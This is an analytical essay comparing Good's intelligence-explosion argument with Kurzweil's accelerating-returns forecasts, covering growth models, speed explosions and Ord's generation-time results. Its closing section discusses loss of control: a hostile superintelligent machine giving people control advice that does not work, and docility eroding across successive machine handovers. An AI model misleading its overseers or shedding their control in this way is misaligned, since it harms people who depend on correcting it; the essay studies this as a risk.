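AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. By this reasoning, understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, and neuroscientists had barely begun that work.

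They doubted that it would speed up, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to expand their theories in increasingly complicated ways. In a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast a computer full of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has spent millions of years shaping each structure for a particular job. According to another passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), researchers find more variation the closer they look, so understanding the brain gets harder as they learn more.

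Kurzweil argues that each discovery makes the next one quicker by providing better tools. Allen and Greaves argue that a "complexity brake" works against this, because each discovery also reveals how much more there is to explain. If better tools double the work researchers can do every decade, but each new advance also takes twice as much work as one a decade earlier, understanding grows at a steady pace. Kurzweil's dates could therefore be wrong even if progress continues.

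Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, apparently without having read it. Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not answered the book's arguments.

Those arguments do address the brake. In the book, Kurzweil claims that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and that researchers already had impressive models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. He also claims, in a heading, that the design of a brain region is simpler than that of a neuron. If so, much of the brain repeats the same patterns, and understanding one patch means understanding many others. This contradicts the claim that evolution shaped every structure separately.

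Kurzweil also accuses many experts of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that they are too absorbed in present difficulties to allow for better tools. His best example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and the plan to finish in fifteen years seemed absurd to them. But if output doubles every year, the fraction completed after *n* years is (2^*n* − 1)/10,000, which exceeds 1 during the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

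The genome project shows that experts can badly underestimate exponential growth, but it does not answer Allen and Greaves. Sequencing the genome was repetitive, and the last stretch of DNA was much like the first, so faster machines directly sped up the work. Allen and Greaves were talking about explanation, which they thought would get harder as it progressed. Sharper scans give researchers more to explain, and Kurzweil had no curve showing how quickly they were explaining it. A thousandfold error in his estimates of brain hardware would delay his forecast by only ten years, but he had no similar limit on the delay from an error about software.

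The argument about neuroscience has turned out to matter less than it seemed to in 2011. The most capable AI systems since then have come from something closer to the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, with engineers training large neural networks on text and other data without a detailed theory of the brain. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore doesn't necessarily slow AI. Kurzweil mentioned this possibility in 2001, when he suggested training neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature. But he thought copying the brain was the most compelling way to get the software, and he relied on progress in brain science to predict when it would arrive. If human-level machines do arrive by 2029, that progress will have had little to do with it.

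## How Kurzweil quoted Good and absorbed his argument

Kurzweil gives Good very little space in his 2001 essay and 2005 book, but he relies on self-improving machines to extend his curve past the point where people think too slowly to keep up.

### One sentence and an epigraph

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil places Good between von Neumann and Vinge in a short history of the word "singularity". He writes that in the 1960s Good described an intelligence explosion that would result from intelligent machines designing their successors "without human intervention". He doesn't name Good's paper or explain its reasoning. In *The Singularity Is Near* he repeats his sentence about Good, changing only the punctuation.

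Kurzweil's sentence is a loose summary of Good's argument. Good's machine is ultraintelligent before it designs anything, whereas Kurzweil requires only "intelligent machines". Good's 1965 passage does imply that people stop doing the design work, but in his 1962 chapter people start the process.

The history in the 2005 book then lists other people who forecast machines smarter than people, including Moravec and Kurzweil himself. Kurzweil describes his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as an account of the increasingly close connection between human and artificial intelligence, and does not link it to Good. He treats Good as one of several forecasters and does not single out Good's argument as different in kind.

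The 2005 book also quotes Good directly. The part of the first chapter that shares the book's title opens with three epigraphs: a remark by the computer scientist Mark Miller that things are going to be really different, a long paragraph from Vinge's 1993 paper, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine with the argument that follows it. Kurzweil then turns to the history of the word "singularity" without discussing what Good said.

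### The condition that the epigraph omits

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil's epigraph ends at "need ever make", with a full stop in place of Good's comma and no ellipsis to mark the cut. Anyone who knows the passage only from this page will think Good made the claim without conditions.

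Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the same passage and keeps the proviso. Vinge then argues that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people. Gizmodo ends its quotation at the same word as Kurzweil but adds an ellipsis, which shows readers that something is missing.

The omission leaves Good's case for an intelligence explosion intact, but it changes what he said people would gain from one. The Vinge epigraph directly above on Kurzweil's page describes a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but a reader would take this to be Vinge's worry and would not learn that Good had made control a condition of the claim in his most famous sentence.

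### "Exactly what is predicted by the formula"

Kurzweil joins the two arguments in a list of principles that follows his history of the word "singularity." He expects machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Their signals will travel at least three million times as fast as those in a brain, and they will be able to read and change their own source code. The speed of human thought will then no longer limit technological change. As the machines improve their own designs, each cycle will be quicker than the last. Kurzweil says this is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for accelerating paradigm shifts.

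Kurzweil brings up the formula, his claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, to answer an objection. If a paradigm shift took three years in 2001 and shift times halve every decade, one will take about seven weeks in 2045 and about a day in 2101. Nobody could learn a new approach to computing in a day, let alone invent one, so some critics concluded that the acceleration could not continue. Kurzweil replies that machines will be doing the work by then.

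This answers the objection well, because the critics assumed that people would always be the designers, and Kurzweil gives a reason to doubt it. But he has not shown that progress will stay on the same curve once machines take over. It could fall below the curve if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, or rise far above it if the machines are very good designers. We can't tell which from the formula, because it summarises a period in which natural selection and then people did the designing.

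Kurzweil's own figures also make the word "exactly" hard to defend. He says elsewhere in the chapter that a machine built like a human brain, but with the circuits of 2004, would think at least a million times as fast as a person. The formula puts the rate of progress in 2029 at about seven and a half times the rate in 2000, and does not reach a millionfold increase until about 2200. Both figures could be right if the pace depends mainly on experiments and factories, which take time however fast the designers think, but Kurzweil did not derive the formula from those delays.

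### Self-improvement as the next stage of evolution

The million-times figure comes from an imaginary conversation at the end of the section, in which Kurzweil has Charles Darwin make Good's argument. Darwin suggests that machines more intelligent than people should be able to design their own next generation. Molly, a character living in 2004, says that people already use machines to design machines. Darwin replies that people still guide the process, and that machines will be able to carry it out themselves once they reach human level. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, calls this a precarious runaway phenomenon, and Darwin answers that evolution is basically the same thing.

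Kurzweil makes the same point more seriously in his six "epochs" of history, in which each stage uses the methods of the last to create the next. In the 2001 essay, he says that the pace eventually became too fast for evolution through DNA, and human technology took over. He expects a similar change from biological thinking to a mixture of biological and machine thinking. This is his best reason for including self-improvement in his law, because if acceleration continued through the first change, it might continue through the second.

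However, the first handover brought an enormous jump in speed. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computer capacity was doubling roughly every year. In the epigraph above Good's, Vinge draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He says animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He therefore expects smarter machines to break with all the previous rules.

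Kurzweil could point out that his chart of milestones runs fairly straight through the first handover, but that may be partly because of how he drew it. In any case, one earlier handover is too little evidence, and it fits Vinge's expectation at least as well as Kurzweil's.

### A thousand fast scientists

Kurzweil illustrates how progress could continue beyond the limits of human thought by imagining 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's scientists and working 1,000 times as fast. One year would be like a millennium for them. They would find ways to become even more intelligent and think even faster. Once they were a million times as intelligent and a million times as fast, they would make a century of progress in an hour. The example first appears in the 2001 essay, and the 2005 book repeats it almost unchanged.

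These totals come entirely from the scientists' speed. A century contains about 877,000 hours, so anyone who works a million times as fast can do slightly more than a century of work in an hour, even without the millionfold rise in intelligence. Likewise, in the first step, a thousandfold gain in speed alone turns one year into a thousand.

But if the 1,000 scientists were no more intelligent than today's, they would do about as much thinking in a year as a million ordinary researchers. The world already has several million, so the scientists' speed alone would not give it a thousand years of progress in a year. Their extra intelligence would have to make most of the difference, and neither Kurzweil nor Good estimates how much it would help.

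Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too. If a tenth of the scientists' work still took as long as ever, a year would bring just under ten years of progress. Kurzweil hopes to remove such delays with nanotechnology, especially assemblers that could build almost any product from molecules by following a digital design. He expected these around 2025, a few years before human-level machines. Nobody has built one, so machines that arrived on his schedule would have to start with ordinary factories and laboratories.

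The thousand scientists are also enhanced people whose brains have become mostly nonbiological. At the end of the fifth chapter, Kurzweil repeats that human scientists and engineers will expand intelligence after merging with machines, although the machine part of their minds will gradually come to dominate. He credited Good with describing a process that runs without human intervention, but he expects one that involves people, at least at first.

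Kurzweil adds that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. This widens the meaning of "human" to include the machines' intelligence, so Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind no longer holds. People who stayed unenhanced would still fall just as far behind.

### One hundred people from a shopping mall

Kurzweil comes closest to Good's reasoning in a passage headed "Runaway AI", also in the fifth chapter, although he does not name Good in the main text. He argues that one strong AI, his term for AI that exceeds human intelligence, would soon become many because machines are easy to copy. The copies would study their own design and produce a more intelligent version, which would do the same. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

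Kurzweil also says that each cycle takes less time than the one before, which he explains as "the nature of technological evolution". Good left the timing open. Kurzweil bases his answer on his own law, but anyone who doubts that self-improvement would keep speeding up will also doubt that the law applies to it.

Kurzweil accepts the logic of runaway AI but thinks it would take time to get going. He gives the example of one hundred people from a shopping mall who are asked to improve human intelligence. Though reasonably well educated, they would not get far even with the blueprint of the human mind. They would probably struggle to build a simple computer, and thinking faster and remembering more would not immediately solve the problem. One hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve a design they had access to. If a machine could match a hundred such experts, then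 a thousand and then a million, all thinking much faster than people, a rapid acceleration would eventually follow.

A machine that passes the Turing test, by holding a written conversation well enough to be taken for a person, would be closer to the shoppers than to the engineers. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass around 2029. He called the period after that an era of consolidation, in which machines would gain the remaining skills and knowledge, and he expected the enormous expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

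The example is a good reply to anyone who expects an explosion as soon as a machine matches an average person. Good's argument requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, and most people can't design machines at all. But the example supports only some delay, and Kurzweil needs one of about fifteen years. In the same chapter, he says that an AI could complete a basic education, which takes a person twenty years, in weeks or less. At that speed, the hundred shoppers could become engineers within months.

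Kurzweil also discusses a harder test, proposed by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in which a machine must convince an expert questioner that it is a leading scientist in the expert's field. He says machines that passed it would be able to improve their own designs, and he expects them to pass in some fields at about the time they pass the Turing test. Other fields would take longer, so he treats the 2030s as a period of consolidation. But a machine doesn't need to understand astrophysics or molecular biology to improve its own software. If computer science were one of the first fields, self-improvement could begin around 2029.

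Kurzweil observes that early programs could prove mathematical theorems and diagnose diseases long before any program could use language as well as a child. This history makes it more likely that a machine might become a good engineer before it could pass for a human in an everyday activity such as shopping.

Kurzweil takes the mid-2040s date from his chapter on computing hardware, not from the shopping mall example. He expects the computers of the 2040s to be billions of times as capable as an unaided human brain. He also expects the machine intelligence in people's brains to keep at least doubling in power each year, "as it has been doing all along". The words "at least" leave room for faster growth, but he doesn't work out how much earlier the date would be if machines sped up their own development. This is close to the mistake Yudkowsky complained about in 2007, of extending Moore's law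 past the arrival of machines smarter than people.

### Cutting people out of the loop

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil states the law more simply, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. This version sounds more like Good's argument than the earlier ones do, though it would apply equally well to human designers. By then, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, adjusted for inflation, as it had when the 2005 book came out. That is one doubling about every sixteen months, slightly slower than the yearly doubling he had reported in 2001.

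Kurzweil expects even faster progress once machines improve themselves. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he says that removing people from AI development will bring "stunning rates of progress", because computers work much faster than people do. He adds that AI theorists jokingly call this "foom", like a comic-book sound effect for progress shooting off the end of the graph.

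If taking people out of the process would speed it up so much, they must have been slowing it down. Every point on Kurzweil's curve comes from a time when people were part of the process, so extending the curve can't show how fast progress would be without them. His argument for stunning progress is based on the speed of machines and doesn't need the curve.

Kurzweil still treats self-improvement as part of the wider trend. He writes that falling computing prices will directly or indirectly enable almost all the breakthroughs in the book, and he expects self-improving AI in the 2030s. The claim about prices is more cautious than his 2005 claim that the formula predicted the machines' accelerating cycle of improvement, because cheap computing could make self-improving AI possible without determining how quickly it would improve.

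In the 2024 book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as people merging with AI, not as AI improving itself. People would connect their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud, expanding their minds millions of times over by 2045. He presents AI as an extension of people rather than a competitor. But in the 2005 book, people enhanced by machines would make the later improvements themselves, which is hard to reconcile with cutting people out of AI development. They could make those improvements only if the enhancements arrived early enough for them to keep up.

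Kurzweil therefore argues that machines could take over from human designers, but he mostly assumes that progress would then follow his law. His later forecasts thus depend on the premise missing from Good's argument. If improvements became much harder with each new machine, progress would fall below his curve, and people could not restore the pace because, by his own account, they would already be too slow. He can support his dates up to the handover with a century of measurements, but he has no more evidence than Good had about how much each later machine would improve on the last.

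## How fast each argument says progress would go

Good published no equations for his intelligence explosion, so anyone who wants to calculate a speed from his argument has to supply the numbers. Kurzweil published equations for his law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

### Where the double exponential comes from

Kurzweil starts with two quantities. *V* is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. With c₁ and c₂ as constants:

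*V* = c₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = c₂*V*

Substituting c₁*W* for *V* gives d*W*/d*t* = c₁c₂*W*, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size. The central idea of Kurzweil's law, that people use better tools to build better tools, therefore produces only ordinary exponential growth when he writes it as an equation.

To make the doubling time shrink, he adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*. He assumes that these grow exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄*t*), and that knowledge grows in proportion to both resources and computing power:

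d*W*/d*t* = c₂*NV* = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄*t*) × *W*

The growth rate of knowledge now grows exponentially too, which makes *W* a double exponential.

All the extra acceleration therefore comes from the growth of *N*, which Kurzweil assumes. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) asked why resources should grow at a steady rate independent of knowledge, when growing knowledge presumably makes the economy richer. Kurzweil describes this feedback in the same appendix but leaves it out of his equations. If *N* is proportional to *W*, then d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W*², and the equation has a finite-time singularity. Sandberg thought that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce such a singularity. That is slightly too strong, because resources that grew only with the logarithm of knowledge would still give a double exponential.

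The equations fit the history of computing badly in another way. They make the growth rate proportional to resources, so if the doubling time fell from three years to one during the twentieth century, resources should have tripled. But by Kurzweil's account, the computer industry grew far more than that. If resources had grown even a thousandfold, the equations would have cut a three-year doubling time to about a day. The extra resources must have accelerated progress far less than the equations imply, as Thorstad's figures on research productivity would suggest.

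Kurzweil's forecasts don't depend on these constants, because he fitted a separate formula to his data on old computers. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil's projection reaches his estimate for one human brain in about 2023, and for ten billion brains in about 2049. The doubling time is roughly four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

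This is a mild double exponential, since the number of doublings per year takes about 57 years to double. Kurzweil also claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. That is a much faster acceleration, and he does not derive it from these equations.

### The curve that Kurzweil set aside

Kurzweil also considers what happens if knowledge, *W*, grows at a rate equal to a power of itself, d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1. The solution is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*)^(1/(*a* − 1)), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. This happens even in what he calls the "modest" case of *a* = 2. He rejects all these curves because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he says the trends so far match a double exponential.

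Even a double exponential passes any fixed limit if it continues for long enough, so finite matter and energy are a poor reason to prefer it to an equation that reaches infinity on a particular date. Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as signs of where the equations stop applying. A growth equation could likewise describe several decades well and fail before its final date, so it should be judged by how well it fits the period before that.

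Kurzweil's appeal to the data is more reasonable, but the doubling times he reports are consistent with both hyperbolic and double exponential growth. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero. A straight line from three years in 1930, the middle of Kurzweil's first period, to one year in 2001 gives 2.2 years in 1958, the middle of his second. It reaches zero in about 2036, when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. A double exponential through the same two points gives 1.9 years in 1958 and never becomes infinite. Both 1958 values are close to Kurzweil's rounded figure of two. The data from all 49 machines might fit one curve better, but the appendix does not compare the two fits.

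A curve can fit past data well and still fail to predict the future. Sandberg describes several attempts to model human population with a hyperbola, and the curves matched the historical figures well. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues put the date of the singularity they predicted, Friday 13 November 2026, in the title of their paper. Population stopped following the curve around 1970.

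According to Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson fitted three periods of ordinary exponential growth to estimates of world economic output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. If growth jumped once more by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. This projection doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curve or Good's argument, but two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

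Kurzweil also derives the double exponential without *N*, from a network effect. He argues that a network of *n* users is worth *n* log *n*, because each user benefits, and a larger network is worth more to each user, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size. If the internet doubles in size, he says, its value to him rises but doesn't double. Applying this to knowledge, he gets:

d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

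where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from *W* = 1, the solution is *W* = exp(e^*t* − 1). Kurzweil prints exp(e^*t*), which solves a slightly different equation but has the same double exponential shape.

This result depends heavily on how a network's value grows with its size, *n*. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking system, valued a network at *n*² rather than *n* log *n*. Kurzweil thinks this is too high, but putting *W*² in his equation would bring back the finite-time singularity. Sandberg shows that a much smaller change, squaring only the logarithm, has the same effect. The equation d*W*/d*t* = *W*(1 + (ln *W*)²) gives *W* = exp(tan *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* ≈ 1.57. Whether the curve stays finite therefore depends on Kurzweil's guess about what the internet is worth to its users, which is thin evidence for how fast engineers will learn to build computers.

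### Good's loop as an equation

A simple way to write Good's loop is:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is the capability of the machines, *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* is the returns exponent, which measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is between 0 and 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, and growth is hyperbolic.

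Good does not specify a value for *r*. He says that each machine could design a better one, which is true whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is 0, capability rises by the same amount each year, and if *r* is negative, each improvement takes longer than the last.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.693 per year, so the initial doubling time is one year when *r* is 1. The table compares three values of *r* with the double exponential ln *A* = 2^*t* − 1, which solves Kurzweil's network equation with the same *k*. All four curves start at the same growth rate.

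| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 (exponential) | Double exponential | *r* = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 20 | 10.6 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 390 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 32 | 3 × 10¹³ | no value |

The hyperbola becomes infinite near year 2.9, so it has no value at year 5. It overtakes the double exponential only about two months before becoming infinite.

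The names of these curves can mislead, because how fast each one rises depends heavily on its constants. The double exponential in the table reaches about 29 trillion after five years because its growth rate doubles every year. If its growth rate doubled every 57 years, as in Kurzweil's formula for computing, *A* would reach only about 36, compared with 32 for the ordinary exponential. A hyperbola can also stay close to the ordinary exponential for years. On a hyperbola, *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)) years, which is about 14 years if *r* is 1.1 and 144 years if *r* is 1.01. With *r* at 1.01, *A* would be about 34 after five years, and no realistic measurement of AI capability could distinguish that from 32.

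Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison also has a threshold of one, but it applies to the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, not to *r*. If that average stays at 1.1, growth is exponential, so *r* is 1. For growth to be hyperbolic, the average would have to keep rising or the time between improvements would have to keep falling.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gains only in proportion to log *w*, and the gains soon stop. Engineers might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find it disappointing, because von Neumann had already made the easier discoveries. Millions of copies would achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", growth is exponential, much as in the present economy, and gradually speeds up as AIs do more of the work.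 Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself quickly enough to pull far ahead.

The philosopher Toby Ord explains how economists now try to work out *r* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published in August 2026. They start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers, *L*, and on the technology already available, *A*:

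d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so twice as many usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent *β* is positive because people find the easier ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, so growth is slower than exponential.

Suppose AI does the research, and *A* measures how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of computers. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and *r* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the gain from more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth in a field of research could therefore go from slower than exponential to hyperbolic when machines replaced the people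 in it.

However, the model describes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. The model may underestimate progress, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but nobody has a good equation for that. Sandberg complained in 2009 of a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Such models are hard to build because they would have to describe minds better than ours. Ord still considered the lack of models an important gap in 2026.

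### Researchers who run on the chips they design

The speed of Good's loop is much easier to calculate if the loop starts from a hardware trend like Kurzweil's. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff calculated it this way in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996, which Chalmers quotes: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year as the researchers experience it, which for human researchers is a calendar year.

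Suppose AIs of human ability take over the design of computers, and they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and an unlimited number would fit into the four years. The growth rate is proportional to the AIs' speed, which corresponds to *r* = 2. The exponential growth of Moore's law becomes hyperbolic because the researchers get faster, even if nobody designs a machine cleverer than a person.

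Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machines become better designers. Hutter's *Can intelligence explode* (2012) also separates the two and compares what participants and human observers might experience. In Yudkowsky's example, the AIs would notice no acceleration in their own work because each doubling would still take two years of their own time, while people outside would see a century of research go by in days.

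Solomonoff also worked out how the timing would depend on money. In his model, a fixed annual budget buys AI researchers, who get cheaper as computers improve, and computers improve faster as the number of researchers grows. Computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. By Sandberg's account, the equations reach a singularity after about four and a half years if the budget is initially enough to add as many AI researchers in a year as there are people in computer science. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over twenty-one, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

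These results assume that each doubling needs no more work than the last. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the one before, the AIs' extra speed would exactly offset the extra work, so every doubling would take two years and growth would be exponential. If each needed three times as much, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress would slow.

The history of chips gives a rough estimate of how much more research each doubling needs. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times during the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad reported, so each doubling needed around 14 per cent more research than the one before. If that continued, each doubling in the speed explosion would take about 57 per cent as long as the last, and the series would still end after about 4.7 years. Falling research productivity on this scale would therefore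 barely delay a speed explosion. It would matter much more if the remaining improvements were far harder than those of the last fifty years, as they might be when chip designers get close to physical limits.

Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes are a bigger problem. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers from ten years earlier. He thinks it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall back to the rate of that time. Much faster computers would not speed up their work in proportion either, because the engineers would still think at human speed. AIs would remove this limit, but not the delays from factories and testing.

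Suppose that six months of the first two-year doubling is spent on factories and experiments, which never get faster, and the rest on thinking. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, approaching six months. Only two doublings finish in the first four years, instead of infinitely many. Computers become a thousand times as fast after about eight years and a million times as fast after about thirteen. With a constant two-year doubling time, this would take twenty and forty years. So a fixed delay removes the singularity, but progress is still much faster than under human researchers.

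### Why the length of the loop matters

The delay from factories is an example of a more general result in Ord's paper. Economists usually write the loop as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, in which any growth faster than exponential leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this is not true of growth in general. His example is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Here *A* grows as a double exponential, the same shape as Kurzweil's curve. This is faster than any exponential, but *A* never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number. This is close to Kurzweil's argument about the value of a network.

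In continuous growth equations like this one, Kurzweil's curve is in a narrow zone between the ordinary exponential and curves with a singularity. Multiplying by another slowly growing factor, log(log *A*), gives a triple exponential, which is also finite at every date. But raising log *A* to any power above 1 makes *A* reach infinity at a finite date. Ord thinks the zone would be little more than a curiosity in these equations, since slightly more duplicated work among researchers, or slightly harder ideas, could easily move growth out of it.

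Ord changes his mind once he accounts for how long the loop takes. A continuous equation treats every improvement as though it immediately helped to produce the next one, but somebody has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do any research. He calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A*², a very strong return. The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes a year, *A* passes three million after five years, whereas the continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², becomes infinite after one. With a fixed generation time, no rate of improvement can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. Returns that would produce hyperbolic growth in a continuous equation produce double exponential growth instead.

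Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires generation times that shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total, and improvements that add up to an infinite total. If the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they keep getting shorter, but not quickly enough. A million generations would take about 14 years, and the total time grows without limit, so there would be no singularity no matter how much each generation improved the machines. But if each generation takes half as long as the last, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time even if every generation adds only 1.

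Good does not say how long each machine would take to design the next. This omission matters because whether growth has a singularity depends mainly on how quickly the machines can shorten that time. Readers of his argument usually ask instead how much better each machine would be than the last.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that self-improving machines could shorten the time each improvement takes to almost nothing. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and gives it instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out unless the model itself gets better. He therefore thinks the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

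If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AIs take over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, it levels off as the machines approach some limit, perhaps in their hardware, algorithms or training data. This sequence is plausible, but it leaves open how fast the machines would work and how high the limit is.

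It is hard to tell from measurements which kind of growth is under way. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone who fits d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* to these figures will conclude that a singularity is coming. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, there is no singularity, and capability grows more slowly than a double exponential. Ord says that no finite stretch of data can settle the question without strong assumptions about the equation, because growth could always speed up after a slow start or slow down after a fast one.

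He solves part of the problem of scale that Felten's chess ratings raised. Switching from a measure to its logarithm can change whether growth looks exponential, but not whether it has a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too.

Ord's results make Kurzweil's double exponential shape more plausible for Good's loop than Kurzweil's own derivations do, but they don't support his dates. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time of computing falls from two years to six months over about 113 years, from 1959 to 2072. In the example with six months of unavoidable delay, AI researchers also start with a two-year doubling time, but it falls to about six and a half months by the end of the sixth year.

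## What each argument implies about danger and control

In Good's argument, a machine makes the improvements, so its aims matter from the first round. People design at most the first machine, and any influence they have over later ones comes through it. In Kurzweil's argument, people and machines make the improvements together and gradually merge, so he expects the result to stay human. He therefore treats the danger of AI mainly as a question of what sort of society builds it.

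### What Good's proviso requires

Good's proviso about docility is odd because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. A hostile machine might give instructions that don't work, and people far less intelligent than it would struggle to notice. So its designers have to make it docile without its advice, before they switch it on.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. He returned to machine motives in the 1962 chapter, where he answered the objection that machines can't have any because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He pointed out that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated. This is a good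 answer but hardly a reassuring one, since a missile will also chase the wrong target persistently.

In the 1962 chapter, Good describes a machine that refuses to design its own replacement as selfish. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, which would give more intelligence to a machine that people already knew was selfish.

The proviso covers only the first machine, although people would need its successors to stay docile too. Suppose each machine has a 95 per cent chance of passing its docility on to the next. After twenty handovers, the chance that the latest machine is still docile is about 36 per cent. For that chance to be 95 per cent, each handover would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, and they might improve along the way, because each docile machine would try to make its successor docile, and later machines would be better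 at it. But a machine with other aims would have no reason to restore the old ones.

### Good's hopes and his reversal

Good was partly an optimist. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind and believed only better thinking could save people from them.

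On this view, delay is dangerous too. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys civilisation, and only an ultraintelligent machine can remove that risk, then waiting fifty years for the machine carries about a 40 per cent chance of such a war. Anyone who believed this would accept a considerable risk from the machine itself to have it sooner.

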